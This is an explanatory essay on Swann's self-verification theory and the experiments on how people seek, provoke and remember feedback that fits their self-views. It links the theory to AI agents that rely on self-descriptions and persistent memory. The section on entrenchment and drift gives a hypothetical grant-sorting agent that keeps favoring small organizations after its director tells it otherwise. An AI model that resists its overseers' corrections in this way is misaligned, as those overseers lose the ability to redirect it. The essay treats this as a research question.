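# Self-verification theory, self-confirming memory and the entrenchment of goals

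## What self-verification theory claims and why it bears on AI agents

William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, developed self-verification theory from 1981 onward. It is a theory in social psychology about self-views, the beliefs people hold about themselves, such as "I am likable" or "I am disorganized". According to the theory, people who are sure of a self-view want others to share it, and they seek, elicit and favor information that confirms it, even when it is unflattering. This tendency is called self-verification. It differs from the more familiar idea of self-enhancement, the tendency to seek or favor flattering information about oneself, whatever one's self-view. Self-verification theory bears on AI agents because some of them now work from written descriptions of themselves, and help to write them.

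### A student who could not take praise

In her memoir *Educated* (2018), Tara Westover recalls how she felt when a professor complimented her: "Praise was a poison to me; I choked on it." She wanted the professor to shout at her instead. In *The Saboteur Within*, Ashokkumar and Swann read the scene as an example of self-verification. Decades of abuse by family members had convinced Westover that she was worthless, and the professor's praise contradicted that belief.

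Their explanation is consistent with Westover liking approval. Five-month-old babies already prefer to look at smiling faces, and adults report liking favorable feedback even when it seems overdone. A person can enjoy a compliment as soon as she recognizes it as one, but to find it wrong she must also compare it with what she believes about herself. Ashokkumar and Swann therefore expect pleasure first and unease afterwards. A memoir can illustrate this prediction but not test it.

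### Where the theory came from

The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley (1902) and the philosopher George Herbert Mead (1934) held that people learn who they are from how others treat them. Swann starts from the same idea in *Identity Negotiation*. Children observe their own behavior, other people's reactions to it, and how their performances compare with those of others, and they gradually draw conclusions about themselves. A girl whose teachers keep giving her the hard problems concludes that she is bright. As such evidence accumulates, her self-certainty (how sure she is of that self-view) rises. Kwang and Swann (2010) argue in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* that this certainty matters because people use firmly held self-views to predict events and decide what to do, so they have a reason to keep those views stable. The theory does not make the same prediction about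 loosely held self-views.

The idea that people protect such beliefs also predates Swann. Prescott Lecky argued in 1945 that people strive for self-consistency, and Swann credits him with the idea that people want others to see them as they see themselves. Fritz Heider and Leon Festinger later built broader theories on the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash.

Swann became interested in self-verification through a puzzle in his own experiments. He and Mark Snyder had studied behavioral confirmation, in which one person treats another according to an expectation and the other comes to fulfill it. Participants became aggressive when their partners believed they were hostile, and sociable when their partners believed they were extraverted. But Swann (2005) recalls in *The self and identity negotiation* that some participants resisted the label and tried to change their partner's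 mind. Swann and Stephen Read published two papers on this kind of resistance in 1981, *Self-verification processes* and *Acquiring self-knowledge* (University of Texas at Austin, *Publications*, 2016). In 1983, Swann published a chapter that combined Lecky's idea with later work in the same tradition.

In Swann's account, people verify their self-views in two ways. They can act on their surroundings by choosing whom they spend time with, dressing to fit their self-view, or behaving in ways that draw the reaction they expect. They can also see more confirmation in their surroundings than is there. Self-confirming memory is an example of the second. A person stores or recalls more of what fits a self-view than of what contradicts it, and ends up with a record that supports the view.

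### Two reasons for wanting confirmation

It is harder to understand why someone would defend a low opinion of herself than why she might form one after bad treatment. Swann gives an epistemic reason and a pragmatic reason for defending it.

The epistemic reason is that people rely on stable self-views to make sense of the world. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, compare these self-views to the rudder of a ship. Events that confirm them make people more confident that they can steer through social life, while events that contradict them make people fear that they do not know themselves. Much else depends on these beliefs, so a person who gives one up may have to rethink much of how she understands the world. Ashokkumar and Swann cite an extreme case from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whose patient William Thompson had such severe memory loss that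 he forgot who he was. Thompson did not know how to act toward other people and could not sustain relationships with them.

The pragmatic reason for seeking confirmation is that being misjudged causes problems in dealing with others. People generally agree, tacitly, to honor the identity each of them has claimed. People whom others underrate have to put up with condescension, while people whom others overrate face demands they cannot meet. Someone who knows she lacks an ability therefore has good reason to resist a compliment that would tempt her into a task where she will fail. Kwang and Swann add that, because confirmation comes from relationships, people will not pursue it where doing so might make them lose the relationship.

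Swann's epistemic reason contains two separate claims. The first is that people want a stable self because it gives them security. The other is that people treat evidence that fits an existing belief, on any subject, as more trustworthy and informative than evidence that does not. This second claim involves no special wish to preserve the self. Swann concedes in a footnote that self-verification is a by-product when people look for the most informative feedback and simply judge confirming feedback to be more informative. Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, calls the evidence for the theory "weak and circumstantial". On the rival credibility account, people choose confirming feedback because they find it believable, not because they want confirmation.

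### Why the test needs people with negative self-views

A man who thinks he is witty and enjoys being told so may want flattery or confirmation, and he would choose the same feedback either way. The two theories predict different choices only when the self-view is negative, because a flattering remark then contradicts the self-view instead of confirming it.

In an experiment with favorable and unfavorable feedback, the two tendencies show up as different statistical effects. Take the preference for favorable over unfavorable feedback in each group, and write *e* for the pull of enhancement and *v* for the pull of verification. If each pull is equally strong in both groups, then:

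- preference among people with positive self-views = *e* + *v*
- preference among people with negative self-views = *e* − *v*

Half the sum of the two preferences gives *e*, the average preference for favorable feedback across both groups, which statisticians call a main effect of feedback. Half the difference gives *v*, an interaction, which means that the effect of the feedback depends on the recipient's self-view. A sample that includes only people with positive self-views gives the total *e* + *v*, and collecting more such data can't separate the two.

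In an invented example, people rate how much they would like to meet someone who has evaluated them. Those with positive self-views give the admiring evaluator 8 and the critical one 3, a preference of 5 points. Those with negative self-views give 6 and 5, a preference of 1 point. Enhancement (*e*) is then 3 and verification (*v*) is 2, so both tendencies are present even though people with negative self-views still slightly prefer the admiring evaluator. If people with negative self-views had instead given 4 and 6, their preference would be −2, *e* would be 1.5 and *v* would be 3.5, so verification would outweigh enhancement.

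Kwang and Swann count both patterns as support for the theory because they require only that the preference for praise be weaker among people with negative self-views. That is a reasonable standard for showing that verification exists, but it does not require showing that people with poor opinions of themselves prefer criticism, which is the claim that made the theory famous. The interaction could also have a different cause, because people who simply disbelieve praise that does not fit their self-views would produce the same pattern.

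The design is hard to carry out because most people think well of themselves. Swann and colleagues gave 486 undergraduates a questionnaire on five attributes, including intellectual ability, athletic skill and looks. Even students in the bottom tenth for self-esteem (their overall sense of self-worth) rated themselves above average on most of the five. A researcher who splits a sample at the median and labels the lower half "low self-esteem" will therefore fill that group with people who rather like themselves, and may then mistake their self-verification for self-enhancement. Swann recommends selecting from the lowest 10 to 30 percent of student samples. He also rejects using negative feedback to lower people's self-esteem in the laboratory, arguing that one or two instances cannot displace a view built up over years.

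Researchers can also run the test on a specific negative self-view held by someone who is otherwise confident. In the same survey, 65 percent of students with very high self-esteem said they were below average on at least one attribute.

Some well-known evidence against the theory comes from studies whose design could not test it. Kwang and Swann note that prominent reviewers treated a single article by Constantine Sedikides (1993) as proof that enhancement is the stronger motive. Five of its six studies did not measure participants' existing self-views, which makes the interaction impossible to calculate. The sixth did, and it found about equal effects, with correlations of .50 for enhancement and .46 for verification.

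People with positive self-views can provide evidence for self-verification only when feedback is more favorable than their own opinion of themselves. In a study of married couples that Kwang and Swann cite, such people were less intimate with spouses who rated them negatively. They were also less intimate with spouses who rated them extremely positively, which a wish for flattery does not explain.

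### How an AI agent comes to read about itself

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Training sets its weights, a very large set of numbers that stay the same between conversations in ordinary use. Everything else that influences a reply has to be in the context window, the text the model can take in at one time. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or file editor, so that it acts over many steps or sessions.

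An agent's context window empties when a session ends, so developers who want continuity have to store text elsewhere and put it back. They commonly begin with a self-description, which the agent reads before it acts and which states what the agent is, what it values and what it aims to do. This text may be in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context window) or in an identity file that the software loads at the start of each session. Developers can also give the agent persistent memory, which consists of notes it writes in one session and reads in later ones. When a conversation outgrows the window, a model summarizes the earlier part, and the agent continues from the summary instead of the original text.

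In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system with all of these parts. Each agent has a profile, a persistent self-description that shows other participants who the agent is supposed to be. Its long-term memory has eight categories, and they regard four of them (self, user, relationship and preference) as carrying the agent's identity. Chronicler helps maintain continuity when a conversation grows too long, and Anima runs on a schedule to reflect, organize knowledge and plan. Their reasons for wanting a stable identity resemble Swann's pragmatic one, since others can then predict what the agent will do and delegate work to it based on its record.

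Stored text can greatly change an agent's behavior without changing its weights. When Nie and colleagues gave a fresh agent records from earlier runs on a benchmark of professional tasks, its mean score rose from 20.64 to 48.44. The records came from the same benchmark, so the gain reflects skill on familiar kinds of work and is not direct evidence about goals.

(Researchers also use "self-verification" for a technique in which a language model checks its own answers, which is a different thing.)

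### Entrenchment and drift

An agent of this kind reads a description of itself, acts on it, writes notes about what it did, and reads those notes the next time. Does this process keep its goals stable or let them drift?

An agent that sorts grant applications for a charity might have a self-description that includes the line "I put small organizations first." After twenty weeks, its memory contains dozens of notes about small organizations it helped, and the director tells it to favor one region regardless of size. If the agent would have switched at once in the first week but now keeps returning to small organizations, this is goal entrenchment, in which a goal becomes harder to change the longer the agent holds it. If many of the small applicants happened to be new, successive summaries might instead turn "small organizations" into "small, new organizations" and then into "new organizations".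 This is goal drift, in which a goal changes gradually without anyone deciding to change it. An agent can also drift to a new goal and then become entrenched in it.

Neither is easy to recognize from outside. A goal that has stayed the same for twenty weeks may be entrenched, or nobody may have tried to change it. The only way to tell is to apply the same correction early and late and compare the agent's responses. An agent also has default tendencies, the ways its training leads it to behave when it is given no self-description or memory. If those tendencies already favor small organizations, the line in the file may have very little effect.

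Research on people explains in detail how a belief about oneself can produce its own support, but it deals mostly with traits such as likability and dominance. Evidence about a trait, such as "I am thorough", does not necessarily apply to a goal, such as "I put small organizations first". Swann suggests a connection between self-views and goals. He proposes that people may work hardest to confirm the self-views they consider important because they see those views as tied to their goals and future plans. Agents' self-descriptions often put traits and goals in the same paragraph, but only experiments can show whether the connection holds for agents.

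## How people choose and provoke feedback that fits their self-view

The outward half of self-verification is the control people have, to some extent, over what others tell them about themselves. A man who thinks he is a poor cook can ask his guests what went wrong with the meal, spend his evenings with friends who tease him about his cooking, or apologize for each dish until the guests agree with him. He may hear and remember their criticism accurately, but because he helped bring it about, it is weaker evidence about his cooking than he thinks.

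### Choosing between two assessments

Some of the clearest results come from people with clinical depression. Swann and his collaborators found that students with high scores on a depression questionnaire preferred unfavorable feedback. Critics objected that such students might be only mildly unhappy, and that people in deeper distress might want comfort more than confirmation. Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, therefore used a structured diagnostic interview to identify 28 people with current major depression, and compared them with 25 people who had low self-esteem but no depression and 20 who had high self-esteem. The depressed and low self-esteem groups had similar average scores on a standard self-esteem scale (18.8 and 20.4 out of 40).

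Participants completed questionnaires and were then told that two graduate students were using their answers to write personality assessments. They were told there was time to read only one assessment, so they had to choose between them based on two short summaries, which were the same for everyone. One summary described a happy, self-confident person and the other an unhappy person who was uncomfortable around others. After choosing, participants rated the accuracy of each summary from 1 to 11.

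| Group | Accuracy of favorable summary | Accuracy of unfavorable summary | Chose unfavorable assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem (20) | 9.70 | 2.45 | 25% |
| Low self-esteem (25) | 6.60 | 6.48 | 64% |
| Depressed (28) | 5.67 | 7.89 | 82% |

The depressed group clearly preferred the unfavorable assessment. The 64 percent figure for the low-self-esteem group is weaker evidence of a preference, because it represents only 16 of 25 people. A split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five if the group had no preference. Participants also rated how much they wanted to read each assessment, on a scale that went up to 11. The low-self-esteem group rated the two almost equally, with 8.2 for the favorable assessment and 8.6 for the unfavorable one, while the depressed group gave them 7.9 and 9.9. Even people with high self-esteem gave the unfavorable assessment 8.4,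 so many of those who turned it down were still curious about it.

People usually chose the summary they thought was more accurate. Of the 22 people with low self-esteem who found one summary more accurate, 11 thought it was the unfavorable one, and all 11 chose it. The other 11 thought the favorable one was more accurate, and 8 of them chose it. Once Giesler and colleagues accounted for perceived accuracy, a person's group no longer predicted how much they wanted the unfavorable assessment.

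Giesler and colleagues treat a rating of accuracy as a measure of how well a summary confirms the reader's self-view. On the credibility account, the same rating shows that people chose the summary they believed. Some participants may also have called a summary accurate because they had just chosen it. Giesler and colleagues acknowledge that the unfavorable summary may have described depressed people better, because it called them unhappy. They also note that they had no comparison group with a different psychiatric condition. Anxiety, which often accompanies depression, could therefore explain part of the depressed group's preference, though it probably doesn't explain the choices of people who had only low self-esteem.

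The same participants had earlier ranked five of their attributes by how much they wanted feedback on each. All three groups tended to rank their better attributes higher, so even the depressed participants wanted some good news. But only 36 percent of the depressed participants put their best attribute first, compared with 48 percent of the low-self-esteem group and 58 percent of the high-self-esteem group. Self-verification theory does not obviously predict this difference, because good news about the attribute a person considers her best would confirm her self-view as well as please her. Giesler and colleagues suggest that depressed people feel uncomfortable with the general tone of praise, even when they think they deserve it.

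### Good traits and bad traits

The same person can want praise for one trait and criticism for another. Swann and colleagues showed this in 1989 in three studies using the five attributes from their student survey. In the first, female students believed that a computer had analyzed their personalities. For each attribute, they chose two of six questions for the computer to answer. Three of the questions invited praise, such as one about the student's greatest asset at sports, and three invited criticism, such as one about her largest problem at sports.

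The main analysis covered 20 women who each rated one of her own attributes clearly good and another clearly bad. They chose two questions about each attribute. On average, 1.30 of the questions about their best attribute invited praise, compared with 0.75 for their worst, so most questions about the worst attribute invited criticism. Overall self-esteem made no detectable difference. A generally confident woman who thought she had no gift for music still tended to ask about her musical failings.

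However, the preference for criticism disappeared when Swann and colleagues analyzed all 42 women, who asked for praise and criticism of their worst attribute equally often. Of these women, 29 percent rated even their "worst" attribute positively. Swann and colleagues conclude that people prefer unfavorable feedback only about traits they see as quite bad. They think this is partly because people tend to be surer of extreme self-views than of moderate ones.

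Asking about a weakness is also a sensible way to improve. Swann and colleagues reply that people mainly seek confirmation of self-views they are certain of, whereas someone trying to reduce uncertainty would ask about traits they are unsure of. This is a good answer to the idea that people only want to settle doubts, but a weaker one to the idea that they want to improve, because a woman can be certain that she swims badly and still want to know what is wrong with her stroke.

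The second study repeated the procedure with 48 pairs of first-year roommates, who expected their roommate to answer the questions at the end of the semester. It produced the same pattern, although the main analysis apparently rested on only ten people. In the third study, 26 students met in groups of four and received invented evaluations attributed to the other three members. One evaluator praised the student's best attribute, one praised the worst attribute, and one criticized the worst attribute exactly as harshly as the student had. The students then compared the evaluators two at a time and said which one they would rather meet again.

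In each comparison that included the person who had praised their best attribute, 22 of the 26 preferred that person. When they had to choose between someone who had praised their worst attribute and someone who had criticized it, 16 of the 26 preferred the critic, but in this small sample the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .069). So most people preferred praise they could agree with, and a majority preferred criticism only when the alternative was praise for something they thought they did badly.

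In *Acquiring self-knowledge* (1981), Swann and Read charged participants for feedback, and Swann reports that participants spent their own money to get feedback that confirmed their self-views. This is better evidence of a real preference than a rating, which is free to give, though how strong a preference it shows depends on how much they had to pay. Across three experiments, men and women sought confirmation of neutral self-views as well as flattering or unflattering ones. The neutral self-views are useful because self-enhancement would not lead people to prefer either answer. But in one of the experiments, participants also said they could learn more about themselves from confirming information than from contradicting information, so they may have paid for what they thought was more informative.

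Choosing confirmation also seems to take some thought. Swann describes a 1990 experiment in which participants chose between a favorable and an unfavorable evaluator, some of them in a hurry or while rehearsing a phone number. Those who were rushed or distracted preferred the favorable evaluator, whether their self-views were positive or negative. People with negative self-views chose the unfavorable one only when they had enough attention to compare each evaluation with their beliefs about themselves. This supports Ashokkumar and Swann's prediction of pleasure first and unease afterwards. It also suggests that the self-view affects the choice, since the preference for criticism disappeared when people could not consult their self-view.

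### Choosing whom to live and work with

Swann argues that choosing whom to spend time with is a particularly effective form of self-verification because a roommate or spouse supplies feedback for months or years, while a laboratory assessment takes minutes to read. Once people have entered a relationship, habit and legal contracts tend to keep them in it, and the confirming feedback continues without further effort.

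Swann and Brett Pelham asked participants how they would like their ideal friends to see them. Those with negative self-views wanted less favorable opinions than those with positive self-views did. In a second set of studies, the opinions people wanted from friends correlated at .65 with the opinions their friends held. This could be because people picked friends who saw them as they wished, or because they grew used to their friends' opinions and came to want them.

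In *Who Wants Out When the Going Gets Good?* (2002), Swann and Pelham report that college students were more likely to plan a change of roommate when their current one saw them differently from how they saw themselves. Students with negative self-views were as eager to leave a roommate who thought too well of them as students with positive self-views were to leave a critical one. Only students who were certain of their self-views, or considered them important, preferred roommates who confirmed them, as the theory predicts.

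The roommate study covers longer relationships than any of the laboratory experiments, but its main measure is what students said they planned to do. Students who said they wanted a new roommate may not have moved. Roommates who misjudge each other may also get along badly for other reasons, such as having little in common.

For couples, the preference seems to depend on the stage of the relationship. *Authenticity and positivity strivings in marriage and courtship* (Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon, 1994) compared dating and married couples. People who were dating felt closer to partners who thought well of them. Married people felt closest to partners who saw them as they saw themselves, even when that view was negative. Swann's explanation is that people can dismiss a new partner's flattery as inexperience, but they expect a longtime spouse to know them well. Another possibility is that people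 who are dating still worry about losing the relationship and take an unfavorable opinion as a warning sign. Because the study compared different couples, it cannot show that people's preferences change after they marry.

Other research on couples appears to conflict with these results. Lackenbauer and colleagues cite studies in which couples were happier and stayed together longer when partners saw each other in an overly positive light. They also cite research linking accurate opinions to healthier relationships, and conclude that people want both. For example, a husband can agree that his wife is disorganized and still think she is the best person he knows. The 1989 experiments are consistent with this, since participants wanted criticism only of particular weak points.

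Schroeder, Josephs and Swann (2004) studied people's wages instead of asking them what they wanted. They measured the self-esteem of 7,758 college students and obtained records of what each employer paid them between 1994 and 1999. They reasoned that employees see a raise as a sign that their employer values them, and that this would bother people with low self-esteem more as the employer came to know their work. After 24 months of employment, people with low self-esteem tended to stay in jobs where their pay was not rising and to leave jobs where it was, while people with high self-esteem were more likely to stay if their pay went up.

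The study has a very large sample and measures what people did, but what the raises meant to them is less certain. People with low self-esteem might have been less competent and left because they felt overwhelmed or were fired. The pattern remained when Schroeder and colleagues controlled for how able people thought they were, which partly addresses this concern. But raises often come with more responsibility, and people may leave to escape it even if they don't mind the compliment. People who have kept a student job for two years are also an unusual group.

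### Provoking the expected reaction

People who cannot choose their company can still influence what others think of them by how they behave. Swann and Read tested this in Study 2 of *Self-verification processes* (1981).

In one experiment, people who thought of themselves as likable or dislikable talked with a stranger. Beforehand, some were led to suspect that the stranger liked them, some that the stranger disliked them, and the rest were told nothing about the stranger's opinion. Participants who considered themselves likable drew more favorable reactions overall, which may be because people who expect to be disliked are less pleasant to talk to. But the gap was largest when participants suspected that the stranger had the wrong idea of them. Those who thought they were likable drew the most favorable reactions when they suspected that the stranger disliked them, while those who thought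 they were dislikable drew the least favorable reactions when they suspected that the stranger liked them.

Poor social skills could explain why people who thought themselves dislikable did worse in general, but not why they did even worse when they expected to be liked. Swann proposed that people try harder to show what they are like when they think someone has misjudged them, and he and Craig Hill later found that people similarly resisted mistaken labels about their dominance. The experiment does not rule out that the effect was unintentional. Unexpected warmth may make people who feel dislikable nervous about disappointing the other person, and nervousness alone can spoil a conversation.

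The result also bears on an old dispute about depression. The psychologist James Coyne argued in 1976 that depressed people want approval so badly that they ask for too much reassurance and drive others away without meaning to. Giesler and colleagues propose instead that depressed people invite unfavorable reactions because those reactions confirm their self-views. If reassurance-seeking fully explained these reactions, people with negative self-views should get the least favorable ones when they suspect they are disliked, because that is when they would seek the most reassurance. Swann and Read found the least favorable reactions when people suspected they were liked. Their participants thought themselves dislikable but did not necessarily have depression, so Coyne's account may still be right about many patients.

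Giesler and colleagues also cite a study that followed students with depressive symptoms over a semester. Those who wanted more negative feedback from their roommates halfway through were more likely to face rejection by the end. In the 1989 roommate study, students who asked for more favorable feedback had roommates who were more eager to keep living with them. In both cases the roommate's attitude may have come first, since a student who senses that her roommate is losing patience has good reason to ask what she is doing wrong.

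McNulty and Swann (1994), in *Identity Negotiation in Roommate Relationships*, dealt with part of this problem by measuring both people's opinions at the start and tracking how they changed. They followed two samples of new college roommates, of 69 and 95 pairs. In both samples, students' initial self-views predicted how their roommates' opinions of them would change. The roommates' initial opinions also predicted changes in the students' self-views, although few pairs showed both effects. Each effect occurred with both negative and positive opinions. Swann later described the students' effect on their roommates as stronger. He reports the same imbalance in study groups of business students, whose members changed the group's opinion of them more than the group changed their self-views.

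Others can come to see a person as she sees herself without anyone trying to make that happen. If a student thinks she is disorganized, and really is, her roommate will learn this within a month from the things she leaves on the floor. Studies of naturally occurring relationships cannot easily separate this kind of learning from self-verification, since both bring the roommate's opinion closer to the student's. Study 2 of *Self-verification processes* is more informative on this point, despite its artificial setting, because Swann and Read varied what participants suspected. The participants' behavior changed in response, so their actual likability cannot fully explain that behavior.

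### Later tests

Kwang and Swann's meta-analysis found no reliable sign of self-verification in questionnaires about how feedback made people feel. In *Consistency over flattery*, Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013) measured reactions that are harder to control than self-reports, because they suspected that people report the feelings they think they should have or do not notice their real ones.

The researchers asked 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard to give a speech in a mock job interview. Thirty seconds into the speech, two trained interviewers began either to smile and nod or to frown and shake their heads. A minute later they interrupted to praise or criticize the performance. The students then reported their feelings before a question session. A wrist monitor recorded their blood pressure throughout. At Berkeley, coders who did not know which feedback each student had received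 watched silent video of the speeches and rated the students' expressions and posture. At Harvard, students made a collage afterwards, and six professional artists judged how creative it was.

On the questionnaires, students reported feeling worse after criticism, whatever their self-esteem. On the other measures, the effect of feedback depended on self-esteem, as self-verification theory predicts. After criticism, students with higher self-esteem had larger rises in blood pressure and looked more upset than students with lower self-esteem. Students with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise.

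This evidence is useful because students cannot easily fake a blood pressure reading, but it is modest. The three interactions had *p*-values between .017 and .03, and each was based on roughly 70 to 115 students. Within the low-self-esteem group, praise raised blood pressure more than criticism did, but that difference was only marginally significant, and facial expressions did not differ reliably between praise and criticism. Ayduk and colleagues also caution that blood pressure and facial expression may partly reflect whether people agree with feedback, as well as how it makes them feel. People with low self-esteem may also have received more criticism in the past, so it may have shocked them less. Because the interviewers decided who received which feedback, the experiments tested how people react to confirmation, not whether they seek it.

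Researchers have also tested people who see themselves differently in different settings. In the first study of *Self-verification and contextualized self-views* (2006), participants judged feedback on a negative self-view that applied only to one kind of situation. Those with more dialectical self-views, who accepted contradictory qualities in themselves, favored confirming feedback more strongly. Someone can therefore seek confirmation that she is shy at parties without wanting to hear that she is shy everywhere. Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues (2013) compared cultures in *Do People Want to be Flattered or Understood?* They call self-verification universal across cultures in their subtitle, but establishing that would take a very broad range of samples.

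Swann wrote in 2005 that more than a dozen replications in different laboratories had left little doubt that people with negative self-views seek negative feedback and negative partners. The five examples he cites date from 1989 to 1993, and he is an author of four of them. Psychologists did not commonly preregister studies (publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data) until about two decades later, so researchers in the early experiments could decide after seeing the data which participants to include in the main analysis. With only 20 or 26 people in a study and several results close to the threshold for significance, a few such decisions could change the conclusion.

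## Whether people attend to and remember what confirms their self-view

People often receive feedback they neither chose nor provoked. Suppose a woman who thinks she is a dull speaker gives a talk, and the audience hands in twenty comment cards, ten admiring and ten critical. Her self-view can survive the praise in several ways. She may spend longer reading the critical cards. She may read all twenty with equal care but remember only the critical ones a month later. Or she may remember every card and decide that the admirers were being polite.

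These are selective attention, selective recall and selective belief, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. They also differ in how easily she could change her mind later. If she remembers the admiring cards but doesn't believe them, she can reconsider them when more arrive, which she can't do with cards she has forgotten.

### Attention

In Study 1 of *Self-verification processes*, Swann and Read tested attention in people who saw themselves as likable or dislikable. Each participant learned that another person had evaluated them, and Swann and Read led some to expect praise and others criticism. Participants then read statements that the other person had supposedly made about them, all vague enough to apply to anyone. Swann reports that people who saw themselves as likable spent longer on the statements when they expected praise, while people who saw themselves as dislikable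 spent longer when they expected criticism.

Kwang and Swann estimated this effect as a correlation of .28 and found no general tendency to read longer when expecting praise. The estimate comes from the only study of attention in their meta-analysis. With 64 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .04 to .49, so the true effect could be negligible or fairly large. Reading time is also an ambiguous measure. People may linger over statements because they like being agreed with or because they expect to learn more from them. They may also be checking each vague statement against examples from their own lives, which takes longer when there are examples to find.

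Feedback that contradicts people's self-view also affects what they attend to, though they may not attend to the feedback itself. In a 1986 experiment, Swann and Hill told people that student clinicians had judged them to be emotional or unemotional. Those whose "diagnosis" contradicted their self-view were afterwards quicker to decide whether words about emotionality described them, but no quicker with other words. The contradiction had apparently brought the self-view to mind. These participants may have been reconsidering it or looking for reasons to reject the diagnosis.

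### Storage and recall

Psychologists distinguish free recall, in which people report what they can remember without help, from recognition, in which they see an item and say whether they have seen it before. If someone recognizes a remark they could not recall, they had stored it but failed to retrieve it.

The earliest evidence on self-views and memory was indirect. Silverman (1964) and Crary (1966) reported that people recalled more incidental information about a task when its results confirmed their self-view than when the results contradicted it. This is memory for the circumstances of the feedback, and people may simply pay less attention to their surroundings when a result upsets or puzzles them.

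Swann and Read tested memory for feedback in Study 3 of *Self-verification processes*. People who thought they were likable or dislikable listened to someone make a series of positive and negative statements about them. Some expected mostly positive statements and others mostly negative ones. After a short delay, they recalled as many statements as they could. Those who thought they were likable remembered more of the positive statements, and those who thought they were dislikable remembered more of the negative ones. The speaker set the pace, so participants could not spend longer on the statements they agreed with, as readers in Study 1 could, but their minds could still wander.

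The bias was strongest when participants expected the statements to confirm their self-view. A self-view may guide memory best when the situation seems to support it. But the result could also reflect guessing, since a participant who remembers only that the speaker was critical can come up with a few likely criticisms, and some will be right. A recognition test that mixes real statements with invented ones can detect this, because people who guess will also claim to recognize the invented ones.

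There is also reason to expect people to remember remarks that contradict their self-view. In *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977) had participants judge adjectives in four ways, including by their sound, by their meaning and by whether they described the participant. In a surprise test afterward, participants best recalled the adjectives they had judged in relation to themselves. Someone who rejects a remark as untrue of her has also had to compare it with herself, which should help her remember it.

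What people would like to be can also affect what they remember. *In Search of Information That Confirms a Desired Self-Perception* reports an experiment that led participants to believe either that extraversion brings success or that introversion does, then gave them false feedback about both traits. In a surprise memory test, participants led to believe that extraversion brings success remembered the extraversion feedback more accurately, and the introversion feedback less accurately, than the other group did. In people who are happy with a self-view, this kind of bias could easily be mistaken for self-confirming memory.

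### How firm the memory result is

Kwang and Swann list a self-verification effect of .50 for recall, among the largest for any kind of thinking they examined. It comes from one study of 22 people by Story (1998), and its confidence interval runs from about .10 to .76. The same study produced a self-enhancement effect of .45, so participants' memories also leaned toward praise in general. Kwang and Swann define recall as a distortion of memory, in which people remember results as more positive or negative than they were. Swann and Read instead counted how many statements of each kind participants recalled, so Story's result does not directly replicate theirs.

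Swann and Read's recall study is not in the table. Kwang and Swann left out Crary's study because it did not contain enough data to calculate an effect. They also omitted the memory data from a 1988 study by Shrauger and Kelly, in which nearly all of the 31 participants correctly recognized all of their feedback. With scores that high, the data cannot show whether one kind of feedback is more memorable, but they do show that these participants had stored feedback that contradicted their self-views, at least for the length of the experiment.

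Brietzke, Barbarossa and Meyer (2024), in *Get out of my head*, ran a more demanding test with students who had watched the television comedy *The Office*. Before the experiment, the students looked at pairs of characters and chose the one they identified with more. They also watched a video of another student, the counterpart, and judged which characters the counterpart was like. Later, in a brain scanner, they learned which characters evaluators had supposedly chosen for them and for the counterpart. The researchers had invented these choices, 58 about the student and 58 about the counterpart, and half of each set agreed with the student's own view of that person. In a surprise test afterwards, the students had to say which character each evaluator had picked.

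Among the 34 students in the main memory analysis, recall of feedback that confirmed their self-view did not differ significantly from recall of feedback that contradicted it (*p* = .07). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, and a study with this few participants would miss a true difference of that size more than half the time. The result therefore does not support self-confirming memory, but it does not rule out a modest bias in either direction.

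When the feedback was about their counterpart, the same students remembered choices that agreed with their impression of that person much better than choices that did not, by nearly a full standard deviation. They also remembered contradictions about themselves far better than contradictions about the counterpart, as the work of Rogers and colleagues would suggest. However, being compared with a sitcom character they did not see as like themselves may not have threatened the students' self-views much. The contradicting feedback also tended to involve characters the students liked less, so a preference for flattering information could have hidden an effect of consistency or produced what looked like one.

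The students had rest periods of about eight minutes between hearing the feedback and remembering it. Scans from these periods showed that activity patterns from the contradicting feedback about the self recurred in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. They recurred more often than the patterns from contradicting feedback about the counterpart, but no more often than those from confirming feedback about the self. The students' brains may have kept processing feedback about themselves whether or not it fit their self-view.

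### Memory for surprises

Self-confirming memory would be unusual if people generally remembered exceptions better than confirmations. In *Person Memory* (1979), Reid Hastie and Purohit Kumar had participants form an impression of a fictional person, for example as intelligent, and then read about things that person had done. Participants were especially likely to recall behavior that did not fit the impression. A common explanation is that people try to work out why a clever man did something foolish and so connect the act to other things they know about him, which makes it easier to recall later.

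Swann disputes this in a footnote, attributing the result to a design flaw. The lists contained fewer contradicting items than confirming ones, and people may have remembered the contradicting items because they were rare. *Cognitive Representation of Personality Impressions* (Hamilton, Katz and Leirer, 1980) did find that people forming an impression of someone were more likely to recall a highly distinctive item. Swann adds that when researchers avoided the flaw, people remembered more of what confirmed their well-formed beliefs. The results for the counterpart in *Get out of my head*, where confirming and contradicting feedback were equally common, fit his argument.

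Outside the laboratory, though, feedback that contradicts a self-view is usually rarer than feedback that confirms it. If people surround themselves with others who see them as they see themselves, they will seldom be contradicted, and each instance may stand out. A woman who thinks she is dull and whose friends agree may remember her one admirer for years. Removing this imbalance from an experiment gives a cleaner test of whether contradiction itself makes feedback memorable, but it also makes the experiment less like ordinary life.

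Two 1992 meta-analyses of this research, one by Charles Stangor and David McMillan and the other by Krystyna Rojahn and Thomas Pettigrew, found that people generally remembered unexpected information somewhat better than expected information. Stangor and McMillan found the opposite for recognition scores that were not corrected for guessing, because people tend to say they have seen what they expected to see. Most of the studies concerned impressions of other people or groups, often formed minutes earlier. Stangor and Diane Ruble had argued in 1989 that people remember exceptions better while an expectation is still forming, and confirmations better once it is well established. A self-view held for decades is a well-established expectation, so Swann's claim could still hold.

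### Criticism that people forget

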